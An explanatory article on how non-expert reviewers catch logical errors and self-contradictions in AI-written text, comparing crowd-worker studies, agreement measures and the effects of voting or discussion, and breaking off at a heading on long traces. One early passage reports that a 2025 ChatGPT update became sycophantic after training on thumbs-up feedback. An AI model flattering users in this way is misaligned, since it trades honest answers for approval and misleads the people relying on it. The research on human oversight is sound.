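# How non-expert reviewers identify errors in AI responses, and how team review changes what they flag

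## What reviewers are asked to do and how their error-spotting is measured

In human review of AI text, people read and judge what a language model has written. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large ones. Their writing is nearly always fluent but sometimes wrong. Researchers want to know how many of the mistakes people without special training notice, what reasons they give, and whether a group does better than one person. The answers depend a good deal on what the researchers asked people to do and how they measured their performance.

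### Who the reviewers are

A lay reviewer, or non-expert, is someone who judges AI text without training in its subject or in the analysis of language. Many are crowd workers, who do short tasks for small fees on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Researchers also hire freelancers through marketplaces such as Upwork, but not all freelancers are lay reviewers. In *Does Human Collaboration Enhance the Accuracy of Identifying LLM-Generated Deepfake Texts?*, Uchendu, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited people with a background in English from Upwork and treated them as experts. Ordinary users also act as lay reviewers when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer.

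AI developers use these judgments to test and train their models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, the company engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection (choosing the better of several answers), safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, although some of that traffic came from the company's own staff. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a training signal in an April 2025 update that turned out sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The company later thought that this signal, combined with other changes, may have contributed to the problem.

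*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant method for training language models on such judgments. People rank several outputs. If more than one person ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority rule. The developer then trains a separate reward model to predict the rankings and uses its scores to adjust the language model. So if reviewers miss an error and rank the answer highly, the reward model learns to give similar answers high scores.

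Coyne also asks why a developer should defer to these reviewers. They may stand in for the developer's own opinion, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise a kind of authority as representatives of the public. Whether an answer contradicts itself is a question of fact, so in error-spotting the reviewers' judgments matter as evidence, and that evidence is only as good as their accuracy.

Studies often leave out how much instruction reviewers received. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025, covering 2,667 tasks in which people labelled or judged text. The papers gave some information about the labellers' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks, but about their training for only 18.7%. Reporting was worse in papers that used people to evaluate a model's output than in those that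 used them to build a dataset. Reviewers may have been trained even where a paper doesn't mention it, but the missing information makes the term "non-expert" hard to compare across studies.

### Logical errors and self-contradictions

A logical error is a conclusion or step that does not follow from the information given. A self-contradiction is a pair of statements in the same text that cannot both be true. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the city library and gets this (invented) answer:

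> The city library opened in 1911. All of its branches lend laptops. The Maple Street reading room lends laptops, so it must be a branch of the library. The library is open every day of the week. If you come on a Sunday, when it is closed, please use the return box.

The logical error is in the third sentence. Every branch lends laptops, but a college or a café might too, and nothing in the answer rules that out. The answer also contradicts itself by saying that the library is open every day and that it is closed on Sunday. A careful reader can find both errors from the text alone, but can't tell from it whether the date is right. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) drew up a list of error types for crowd workers to mark. They gave claims like the date a separate label, "Needs Google", and told the workers not to look them up.

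Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, built an automatic detector on the same property. If two sentences contradict each other, reasoning alone can establish that at least one is false. They produced their pairs by prompting a model twice for the same information, so their definition is slightly broader than a contradiction within one answer. They found no text online that could verify or refute the claims in 35.2% of the contradictions from the 2023 ChatGPT, so the contradiction may be a reader's only warning. It does not show which sentence to believe, and in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both were false.

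In practice, a reader can spot a contradiction only by remembering the first statement when they reach the second, and the two may be a page apart. Logical errors can be easy to miss when the conclusion is true. If the Maple Street reading room is in fact a branch, a reviewer who knows that could easily accept the bad inference.

### Four tasks

The simplest task for reviewers is to accept or reject the whole answer. This is quick and close to what users already do. But a reviewer who rejects the library answer because she wrongly believes the library opened in 1923 gets the same credit as one who noticed the problem with Sunday.

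Asking reviewers to mark a span avoids this problem. The reviewer highlights the words at fault and usually picks a reason category from a fixed list, such as "logical error". Dou and colleagues' workers highlighted the smallest stretch of text that contained the problem, chose a type and a severity, and explained their choices in a sentence or so. Spans are difficult to score, however. If one worker highlights "every day of the week" and another highlights "when it is closed", a word-by-word comparison counts them as disagreeing, even though they noticed the same problem.

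Researchers can ask reviewers of a worked solution, such as one to a mathematics problem, to name the first wrong step or say that there is none. This question has one right answer, and reviewers can ignore later steps that are wrong only because of the first mistake. They do have to follow every step up to that point. A reviewer who names step 5 when the first error is in step 3 has missed the error and, if step 5 follows correctly from step 4, has also raised a false alarm.

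Uchendu and colleagues tested whether people could identify machine-written text. They showed participants three-paragraph news articles in which one paragraph came from GPT-2, a model released in 2019, and asked which one it was and why. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The reasons participants could choose included "contains logical errors" and "contradicts previous sentences" as separate items, which makes the study useful for comparing the reasons of individuals and teams. But the study's accuracy figures don't measure error-spotting, because it didn't ask participants whether anything in the article was wrong. A reviewer could spot a real contradiction and still choose the wrong paragraph, since journalists also contradict themselves and a machine-written paragraph can be free of errors.

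### Misses, false alarms and agreement

A miss is a real error that a reviewer does not flag, and a false alarm is a flag on something that is not an error. Many papers report the same information as recall, the share of real errors that the reviewer flagged, and precision, the share of flags that landed on a real error. Both measures are needed because a reviewer could avoid every miss by flagging everything, or every false alarm by flagging nothing. Dou and colleagues described their single workers as having high precision and low recall. Most of what a worker marked was a real error, but each worker missed many, so they assigned ten workers to every paragraph.

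A low catch rate can mean that reviewers were not reading, rather than that the errors were hard to spot. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) included an attention check, designed to be simple and visible, in a task for crowd workers. Only 24% passed, despite screening, several pilots and a bonus for passing. The paper concludes that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks with long texts and potentially subjective judgments, which seems too sweeping a conclusion to draw from one task.

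To count misses, researchers need an answer key. They can plant the errors, have experts label the text, or take the reviewers' majority view as the truth. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, describe the last two practices, which produce "gold" and "silver" labels respectively, and warn that for some items the truth may be unknown or contested. Dou and colleagues scored each worker against the other nine, so flagging a subtle error that no one else noticed lowered a worker's precision.

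When there is no answer key, researchers tend to report how far the reviewers agree. The plain percentage is misleading when errors are rare. If two reviewers each flag 3 sentences out of 100 and only one sentence is flagged by both, they agree on 96 sentences, but 95 of those are sentences neither flagged. Agreement statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha correct for this. Alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random. It is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for chance agreement. For these two reviewers, it is about 0.32.

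Dou and colleagues cautioned that, even with this correction, alpha could look deceptively high for rare error types such as faulty arithmetic, where 99% of the text carried no such mark. They added a simpler measure, which takes the text that at least one worker marked with a given error and calculates how much of it a second worker marked too.

Even real agreement doesn't show that reviewers are accurate. If three reviewers all accept the library answer, they agree perfectly but have all missed the same contradiction. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications on the quality of labelled data and interviewed ten researchers, distinguish reliability (whether the measurement would come out the same again) from validity (whether it is correct). People can agree because they have all misunderstood the instructions in the same way.

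Reviewers can disagree because a text is ambiguous, as well as because they are careless. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers' labels matched those of other human coders less well than language models' labels did, which suggests a problem with the workers. But the workers also disagreed with each other more on texts that were ambiguous by other measures. Their Gini impurity, roughly the chance that two randomly drawn labels differ, was 10 percentage points higher on texts that had split the other human coders than on texts where those coders were unanimous.

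### Three reviewers and a rule

Pooling means combining separate judgments by a rule, such as majority vote, without discussion. For example, three reviewers working independently might each catch a given error with probability 0.4 and raise a false alarm on a sound answer with probability 0.1. If any one flag is enough to reject an answer, the team misses an error only when all three miss it. The probability of that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so the team catches 78% of errors. It also wrongly rejects 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of sound answers. If rejection requires two flags, the catch rate is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or 35%, and the false alarm rate falls to 3%. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 100 answers, of which 20 contain an error.

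| Rule | Errors caught | False alarms | Bad answers rejected (of 20) | Sound answers rejected (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 40% | 10% | 8 | 8 |
| Any one flag of three | 78% | 27% | about 16 | about 22 |
| At least two flags of three | 35% | 3% | about 7 | about 2 |

The two-flag rule catches fewer errors than one person working alone because each reviewer misses errors more than half the time. The standard argument for majorities, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century, is that if independent voters are each right more often than not, the majority is right more often still. Coyne mentions reasoning of this kind as a possible defence of majority verdicts on objective facts. But when each voter is right less than half the time, the majority is right even less often. The majority does help on sound answers, where these reviewers are right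 90% of the time.

The independence assumption is also weak, because some errors are harder than others and reviewers tend to miss the same ones. If each reviewer catches half of the errors with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.1, the average is still 0.4, but the any-flag rule catches 62% of errors instead of 78%. It catches 27% of the hard errors, and the two-flag rule catches 3% of them. Adding more reviewers of the same kind therefore improves detection of hard errors only slowly.

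### Seeing votes, and talking

Researchers can also let reviewers influence one another. The lightest way is to show each person what earlier reviewers chose, as Uchendu and colleagues did with their crowd workers. A worker who sees that most people chose paragraph 2 does not learn why. She may reread paragraph 2 more carefully or just go along with the majority, and her answer alone will not show which she did. Either way, her vote is no longer independent, so the arithmetic above no longer applies.

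In discussion, or deliberation, reviewers exchange reasons in speech or writing before they give final answers. Uchendu and colleagues' freelancers did this in groups of three over video calls. Reconciliation is narrower, because only reviewers who disagreed on an item go back over it together to settle on one label. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used it to check their own reading of 41 papers, and a third person decided the cases that remained unresolved. Reconciliation doesn't catch items on which both reviewers made the same mistake, because they revisit only their disagreements.

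Discussion could help a team decide which lone flags are right. Exactly one of the three reviewers above catches the error 43% of the time, which is the difference between the 78% of errors that at least one reviewer catches and the 35% that at least two catch. On sound answers, exactly one reviewer raises a false alarm 24% of the time. A voting rule has to treat all these lone flags alike, but reviewers who talk can check them. "It says open every day, and then it says closed on Sunday" takes a few seconds to check, and a reviewer who has flagged a correct step because she misread it can have the step explained to her. If that always worked, the team would catch 78% of errors with hardly any false alarms. It could even catch some of the 22% that all three miss when they work alone, since one person's remark may prompt another to look.

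But a reviewer who is the only one to spot an error also has to hold out against two people who saw nothing wrong. She may conform and drop the point, either to avoid a fuss or because she takes their agreement as evidence that she is mistaken. A group that always followed its majority would be back at 35%, below what any of its members manages alone. A confident member with a bad argument could lower the rate further by persuading two people who had both seen the error that it wasn't one.

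## Crowd workers marking errors in generated passages

By 2021, crowd workers could no longer reliably tell human writing from that of GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. Dou and colleagues thought the same people might still be good at marking specific words and explaining what was wrong with them. Later researchers drew on the error types in their framework, Scarecrow. For instance, Uchendu and colleagues derived the seven reasons their participants could choose from using Scarecrow.

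### The ten error types

Dou and colleagues wanted error types that made linguistic sense, that models actually produced, and that an ordinary person could learn in an hour or two. They revised their list over several pilot rounds, in which 30 crowd workers made 750 passes over 60 paragraphs without a fixed set of labels. The final list therefore leans towards problems that lay readers notice unprompted.

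Five of the types concern language. Text can be ungrammatical, redundant, self-contradictory, "off-prompt" (unrelated to the opening sentence or in conflict with it) or "incoherent" (confusing in some other way). Three concern facts: bad math, "encyclopedic" errors, such as calling Justin Trudeau the prime minister of Japan, and "commonsense" errors, such as a dress made at a spa. The last two, "Needs Google" and "Technical Jargon", mark places where a reader would need outside help, whether or not anything is wrong.

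Scarecrow has no type for logical errors. Dou and colleagues' description of commonsense errors includes basic reasoning, so a worker could mark a bad inference as that type or as "incoherent". But the inference about the Maple Street reading room in the invented library answer fits neither type well, because it doesn't contradict common sense and it reads smoothly. Scarecrow is therefore much more useful for studying self-contradiction than for studying conclusions that don't follow. Researchers can study those conclusions better by having people check a worked solution step by step.

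### Training, and what a mark contains

Each worker first took a course and test, which paid $40. Ten exercises in marking a named type of error were worth 50 points, ten multiple-choice questions were worth 30, and marking the errors in a full paragraph was worth 20. Dou and colleagues had found seven errors in that paragraph, and finding five of them earned all 20 points. The pass mark was 90, so a worker could miss two of the seven errors, in a text she knew was a test, and still qualify.

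Workers who passed earned $3.50 a paragraph and typically spent three and a half minutes on each. They read the first sentence of a news article from January 2020, then a continuation of 80 to 145 words and punctuation marks, without knowing whether a model or the original journalist had written the continuation. For each error, they marked the span, chose a type, wrote an explanation and rated the severity from 1 (a small problem) to 3 (almost ruins the text). For a self-contradiction, they also highlighted the earlier statement.

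In one training example, a passage says that the Mall of America will lay off and furlough hundreds of employees, then claims that the mall has "no plans to restrict the number of hours workers can work". The crowd worker marks the second statement as the error and the first as the statement it contradicts. She also has to explain that furloughed employees are on compulsory leave, so the mall has cut their hours to zero.

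A stubborn reader could argue that the second statement is about the staff who remain. Another training example is an even weaker case of self-contradiction. McDonald's considers a design to replace its cardboard packaging, and a spokesman then talks about a design that uses fewer plastic bags. Both could be true, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Workers probably applied the label to some similarly weak cases.

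### Contradictions in weak and strong models

Ten workers marked each of 1,308 paragraphs, marking 41,862 spans in total. The paragraphs came from journalists and four models. GPT-2 Small has 117 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), GPT-2 XL and Grover have 1.5 billion each, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Grover has the same design as GPT-2 XL but was trained on news articles.

Dou and colleagues compared text from four models with human writing by the share of it that workers had marked. Incoherence and commonsense errors became less common with larger models and with training on news, and human text had the fewest. Self-contradiction, however, was rare in GPT-2 Small, more common in the larger models, and rarer again in human writing. Dou and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 Small's text was so muddled that it seldom made a clear point it could later contradict. This seems right,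 and it means that a low count of contradictions is reassuring only if the text is otherwise coherent. Current models write far more coherently than any of the four, so these rates are out of date.

### When a second worker marks the same words

Dou and colleagues reported Krippendorff's alpha values between 0.71 and 0.99 for the different error types, with 0.87 for self-contradiction. Those values are much too high. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) pointed out in *SNaC*, a study of machine-written summaries of books and films, that they show raw agreement, without the correction for chance that defines alpha. With that correction, alpha for three of the ten workers averaged 0.14 across all error types and 0.05 across the worst five.

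Dou and colleagues' simpler measure is more useful here. It is the share of marked text to which a second worker gave the same label. The table shows this share alongside the number of marks that ten workers together made on an average GPT-3 paragraph, at the settings used to compare the models.

| Error type | Marks per GPT-3 paragraph, ten workers together | Marked text that a second worker marked too (all sources) |
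|---|---|---|
| Off-prompt | 3.3 | 61% |
| Incoherent | 1.9 | 49% |
| Redundant | 2.3 | 38% |
| Grammar and usage | 2.5 | 30% |
| Bad math | 0.2 | 30% |
| Self-contradiction | 1.2 | 26% |
| Commonsense | 0.8 | 20% |
| Encyclopedic | 0.3 | 12% |

So for about three-quarters of the text that anyone called self-contradictory, nine out of ten trained workers did not use that label.

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, since workers who notice the same problem may mark different spans or choose different labels. Goyal and colleagues measured the effect of differing spans for inconsistencies within a summary, with three crowd workers on each text. Of the text that anyone marked, a second worker had also marked 14%, or 23% once the researchers merged overlapping spans. Differing labels also lowered agreement in *Real-World Summarization*, where two people marked errors in the same summaries.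 The F1 between their marks, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was between 0.11 and 0.20 when the error type had to match and between 0.28 and 0.34 when it didn't.

The low agreement seems to come from both the difficulty of the task and the workers themselves, not just from a lack of expertise. Goyal and colleagues marked ten of the book summaries themselves, and even after merging, at least two of the three authors had marked only 37% of the text that any of them called inconsistent. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, however, crowd workers agreed less with other human coders than those coders did with each other, even on labelling tasks where the coders agreed well.

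### One mark out of ten

When one worker marks a sentence and nine do not, the right conclusion depends on how easy the error is to see and how many errors the text contains.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 1 sentence in 20 contains a contradiction, and that each of ten independent workers catches 40% of contradictions and wrongly flags 2% of sound sentences. Then 4% of sentences with a contradiction will get exactly one mark, compared with 17% of sound sentences. A sentence with one mark therefore has about a 1% chance of containing a contradiction, down from 5% before the workers reviewed it, because the nine missing marks are stronger evidence than the single mark.

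If the contradictions are subtle and each worker catches only 10% of them, a sentence with one mark has an 11% chance of containing a contradiction, and a sentence with two marks has a 40% chance. If half of all sentences contain a subtle error, a single mark is right 70% of the time.

This may explain why researchers disagree about marks made by only one worker. Goyal and colleagues found that their workers' marks tended to identify real errors even when nobody else had marked them, so they kept every mark. One summary of Thomas Hardy's novel *Far from the Madding Crowd* said that a shepherd's reputation made it hard for him to find work, without explaining what was wrong with his reputation. Only one worker marked this omission, and Goyal and colleagues judged that she was right. But their summaries had around 30 coherence errors each.

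### False alarms on good writing

Dou and colleagues' cleaner texts gave a very different result. With the best settings for how GPT-3 picks each next word, workers marked about as much of its text as of the journalists'. One of the researchers then reread 160 of these marks, ten of each of the eight error types from each source. After adjusting for how common each type was and leaving out stray links and advertisements in the news text, they estimated that 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text were legitimate, compared with 9% of those on the journalists' text.

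After the correction, GPT-3 made roughly five times as many real errors as journalists, though the two had looked equally clean in the uncorrected marks. The exact figures are uncertain because one person judged a small sample, but the gap is large. It also fits poorly with Dou and colleagues' description of a single worker as a high-precision judge, which they supported by scoring workers against one another.

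Workers seem to have raised more false alarms on the better writing, since they marked a similar number of errors in total even though it contained fewer real ones. Having fewer real errors would have lowered precision even if the number of false alarms had stayed the same. Workers may have raised more because people who are paid to look for errors feel they ought to find some, but that is a guess.

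Marking more paragraphs won't solve the problem of false alarms. When Dou and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 50 GPT-3 paragraphs, the number of self-contradiction marks typically varied by about 20% from sample to sample. That is steady enough for many purposes, but most of the marks could still be false alarms. If workers raise false alarms more often on one source than on another, comparing the two by their counts is unsafe.

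People also find it harder to agree on errors when the text is well written. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), people marking translation errors agreed with each other at an F1 of at most 0.51, and they agreed less on minor errors than on major ones. In nearly perfect translations several paragraphs long, they often disagreed about whether a small flaw was an error.

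### Hand-checking people and models in 2025

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, repeated this kind of check with newer text and compared people with language models. They had models write short texts, such as weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports, from tables of data. Crowd workers saw the data beside the text and marked spans as contradictory, not checkable, misleading, incoherent, repetitive or "other". "Contradictory" meant that the text conflicted with the data, so there was no separate category for text that conflicted only with itself.

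Of 230 people who tried the qualification task, 50 passed by scoring an F1 above 0.5 against the researchers' marks on five texts. This threshold was strict, because the researchers averaged only 0.444 against each other on the set of 12 texts from which those five came.

Six models did the same task with the same guidelines. Kasner and colleagues then judged 108 marks by the crowd workers and 108 by the models.

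| Verdict on the mark | Crowd workers | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49 | 52 |
| Partially correct | 4 | 14 |
| Wrong category | 17 | 13 |
| Incorrect | 31 | 26 |
| Undecidable | 7 | 3 |

They put the crowd workers' share of correct marks at 45.3%. The other 55% were not all false alarms, because a mark in the wrong category can still point to a real problem. If those marks and the partially correct ones are counted as successes, 65% of the workers' marks pointed to a real problem and 29% were plainly wrong. The 65% figure is better for a study that only needs to know where the errors are, and the 45% figure is better for one that compares the reasons people give.

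The workers also missed many errors. Only 51% of the text in model marks that the researchers judged correct overlapped with anything a worker had marked, and only 24% overlapped with a worker's mark in the same category. Using the workers' marks as the answer key would have meant counting many of the models' correct marks as false alarms.

The check also has limits. Seven of the researchers divided the models' marks among themselves, and only one person judged each mark. For both models and workers, they sampled equal numbers of marks from every category, which gives rare categories more weight than they have in practice. The models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so the near tie is weak evidence about current ones. Even then, the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, had 12 correct marks out of 18, and the weakest, GPT-4o, had 5.

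### Finding the rare bad summary

Much of the disagreement so far is about which words to mark and what to call the problem. Accepting or rejecting a whole text avoids both issues, but this is also hard when bad texts are rare. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, used an existing collection of machine-written news summaries from 2021. Crowd workers and developers of summarisation systems had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Li and colleagues counted a rating of 3 or below as unacceptable and treated the developers' ratings as correct.

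The quality closest to error-spotting is consistency, which here means that the source article supports everything in the summary. The developers rejected 9.6% of summaries on consistency. The crowd workers' ratings caught 17% of those, and the developers had also rejected only 8% of the summaries that the crowd workers rejected. Random rejections would have matched the developers' 9.6% of the time.

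Of 1,000 summaries, about 96 would be inconsistent. At these rates, the crowd workers would catch 16 of them and wrongly reject nearly 190 consistent ones. GPT-4, a model from 2023, would catch 68 and wrongly reject 37. But GPT-4 was unreliable on other qualities, and found fewer than half of the summaries that the developers considered badly organised.

Averaging the crowd workers' ratings did not identify poor summaries better than the best single set of crowd ratings on any of the four qualities. One would expect this when the individual judgments carry almost no information. Combining three strong models, however, slightly improved results on every quality.

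Overall agreement would not have shown most of this, since a reviewer who approved every summary would have matched the developers 90% of the time. Li and colleagues also found that the developers had accepted some summaries with spelling mistakes as fluent, while the models had flagged those summaries.

### Marks as candidates

Given these results, non-experts' raw marks are hard to defend as an answer key, particularly for text that is mostly good. They are more useful as a list of places to check. Self-contradictions are quick to check against the passage because a Scarecrow mark includes both conflicting statements and a written explanation. One worker wrote, "How can they end up with a title if they lost in the finale?" Another pointed out that villagers had rescued a girl from her house in one sentence and found her near a tea stall in another.

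For *JuICE* (2026), a collection of cultural and linguistic errors in models' answers, two people who had spent at least half their lives in the relevant country marked each answer independently. Each then reviewed the other's marks, and both reviewed further marks that language models had made to catch errors the people had missed. A mark stayed only if every human reviewer accepted it.

This should remove many false alarms, and the models' suggestions may help reviewers find some errors they missed. But because the rule gives each reviewer a veto, a subtle error that only one person notices is left out of the collection if they cannot convince the other. A model that later finds that error will be marked wrong.

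## Non-experts finding the first wrong step in a model's reasoning

Crowd workers who mark errors in free prose often disagree about which words to mark. People agree much more when they only have to find the first wrong step in a worked solution to a small problem. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, used this task to build BIG-Bench Mistake. It contains 2,186 traces, each a series of reasoning steps that Google's PaLM 2 model wrote out on the way to an answer.

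### Four small puzzles

People labelled the traces for four kinds of problem. In word sorting, the model puts a list of words in alphabetical order. In tracking shuffled objects, it follows who holds what through several swaps. In logical deduction, it works out the order of several things from clues. In multistep arithmetic, it evaluates a long expression. A program did most of the labelling for a fifth task, closing brackets in the right order.

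For each of the four tasks, Tyen and colleagues picked 300 traces, 255 with a wrong final answer and 45 with a right one. They wanted plenty of mistakes because human labelling is expensive, but they included some right answers because those traces can also contain a faulty step. At least three people with no expertise in the subject read each trace, following written guidelines. They marked each step as correct or incorrect, starting from the top, and stopped at the first incorrect one. If they disagreed, the researchers used the majority label.

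| Task | Average steps per trace | Traces with a mistake, of 300 | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 266 | 0.979 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 260 | 0.998 |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 294 | 0.996 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | 238 | 0.984 |

Even the lowest alpha, 0.979, means that the annotators disagreed only about 2% as much as they would have by labelling at random.

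In the logical deduction row, 294 traces contained a mistake but only 255 had a wrong answer, so at least 39 of the 45 traces with right answers contained a faulty step.

### A wrong step and a right answer

In one trace, the model has to sort the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". In outline, its steps are:

1. The first letters are h, p, p and c.
2. "Credulity" comes first and "hypochlorite" second, with "ponderosa" and "phone" still to be decided.
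3. The second letters of those two words are o and h.
4. "Phone" comes before "ponderosa", so the order is "credulity", "phone", "ponderosa".
5. The answer is "credulity", "hypochlorite", "phone", "ponderosa".

The first mistake in this trace is in step 4, which drops "hypochlorite". The word reappears in step 5 without explanation and the answer is correct, so someone who checked only the answer would find nothing wrong. If step 5 had followed from step 4, the final answer would have had only three words, and annotators might have disagreed about whether to mark step 5 wrong for the missing word or right for following from the step before. Annotators avoid that disagreement by stopping at the first mistake.

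Even step 4 is arguable. It puts its three words in the right order, and it is a mistake only because the step is supposed to carry the whole list forward. Without a rule about that, reviewers could easily have disagreed.

### Why the annotators agreed

Tyen and colleagues chose these tasks partly because mistakes in them were likely to be unambiguous. Reviewers have all the information they need in front of them, and can check a step by using the alphabet, doing simple arithmetic or following a few clues. The binary choice also removes the disagreements that arise in free prose over which span to mark and what type of error it contains.

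The researchers also removed ambiguities as they found them. The original prompts for logical deduction used question marks as notation, and annotators couldn't tell whether one was a mistake, so the researchers replaced them with words. Annotators could also click on a word to highlight it everywhere in the trace, which makes it easier to notice when a word such as "hypochlorite" has gone missing.

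Annotators could also see the correct final answer, along with a warning that a trace might reach it by faulty steps. Seeing the answer probably helped a lot, because someone who knows that a trace's answer is wrong can keep looking until they find the mistake. People using a chatbot usually don't have the correct answer to compare against.

The annotators could still have missed the same mistakes, and the data would not show it, because the researchers treated the majority label as correct. This may have happened with arithmetic, where 255 traces had a wrong answer but only 238 contained a marked mistake. The annotators therefore found nothing wrong in at least 17 traces with wrong answers. These were not necessarily misses, because the researchers required an exact match with the expected answer and would have counted a correct answer in an unexpected form as wrong. They had also deleted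 a faulty opening step from every arithmetic trace.

### What trained reviewers achieved

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReaLMistake, a collection of 900 responses from GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 70B, intended to capture errors closer to those in everyday use. The models had to write a mathematics problem that met several requirements, check each part of a claim against evidence, or decide whether a factual question could be answered. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students trained on practice cases, then spent about 90 hours labelling whether each response contained an error. A second person verified each label.

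To see how well people could do this, the researchers had three annotators judge 35 responses from each of six sets, one for every combination of task and model. Their average F1 was 95.7 out of 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average would be. On GPT-4's mathematics problems, for example, everything the annotators flagged was a real error, but they caught 81.8% of the errors. The F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.818 / 1.818, or 90.0, even though they missed nearly one error in five.

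F1 also doesn't count the sound responses that reviewers correctly accept, so it overstates how well they do when errors are common. Depending on the set, 62% to 81% of responses contained an error, and someone who flagged every response would have averaged an F1 of about 83.

The annotators' score is still well above that, but they were trained academics, and the labels they had to match also came from trained annotators. The academics caught 99% of the errors in Llama 2's responses and 88% of those in responses from GPT-4, the stronger model, although with 35 responses in each set the gap comes from only a few cases.

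### Students checking short solutions

Researchers can plant errors to measure how often non-experts miss them. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 125 undergraduates who checked solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student judged ten solutions of four to seven steps and had to identify the faulty step in any solution they thought was wrong.

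One group read plain text. The other groups used interactive displays with the problem and a summary of its key numbers on the left, the solution on the right, and a consistent colour for each variable. These displays showed the solution as highlighted text, as lines of simple code, or as a graph whose lines connected each quantity to the ones calculated from it.

| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
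|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

With plain text, university students missed about a third of the wrong steps in problems meant for children. The graph cut that share by more than half. The three interactive displays did not differ reliably from one another, and neither did the times. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test statistic for accuracy, finding the step and time, which is probably a copying error. However, their separate comparisons of plain text with the graph support the improvement in both accuracy and finding the step.

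Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who answered "incorrect" every time would have judged 90% correctly, better than any group did. This strategy would not have helped much with the full task, because students also had to name the wrong step. But the imbalance means that the first column mostly measures how often students noticed faulty solutions. The plain-text group noticed between 71% and 82% of them, depending on how it judged the one correct solution. The study provides little evidence about false alarms, which matter more in ordinary use, where most solutions to easy problems are right.

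*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) included more error-free traces. Its 50 participants, recruited in university classes, read short GPT-5 traces in six formats, some with a planted error. They did best with the simplest step-by-step text, identifying the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raising false alarms on 7.7% of error-free traces. When the model wrote a plan and then carried it out, they found 57.1% of the faulty steps and raised false alarms on 19.2% of error-free traces. Yet 26% of participants chose this format as their overall favourite, more than chose any other. A format that split the problem into smaller questions revealed errors nearly as well as the simplest text (90.5%), but it had the most false alarms (20.8%).

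This result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that structure helps, because the two studies changed different things. Zhou and colleagues displayed the same reasoning in different ways, while Lim and colleagues prompted the model differently for each format, which also changed the wording, length and level of detail.

Their false alarm rates also rest on very few judgments. Each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study, and the rates of 7.7% and 20.8% are consistent with 2 false alarms in 26 traces and 5 in 24. The high catch rate may not carry over to ordinary use, because participants saw the same problem in all six formats, and anyone who had already read a sound version could compare it with the faulty one.

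### Contradictions are easier to see than gaps

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied moral judgments, which, unlike arithmetic, don't have an answer that readers can check. They showed each of 800 crowd workers a picture, a short scenario and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable, then asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

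Workers flagged 69.0% of the reasoning chains with a planted contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound chains. The 69.0% figure combines two kinds of error, because "contradiction" covered both statements that conflicted with each other and conclusions that earlier steps didn't support.

The low rate for missing steps makes sense, because readers can spot a contradiction by comparing two statements but can notice a gap only by working out what should be there. Some workers may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to need stating, in which case accepting the chain was reasonable. The dropped word in the sorting trace is also a gap, but the annotators there had a definite list to check it against.

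Workers also flagged fewer chains with confident phrases such as "without doubt" (41%) than chains with neutral wording (47%). These figures appear to include the sound chains, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. Workers who agreed with the model's verdict were also less likely to report an error, but this is only a correlation, and finding an error may have caused some workers to disagree.

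### Long traces

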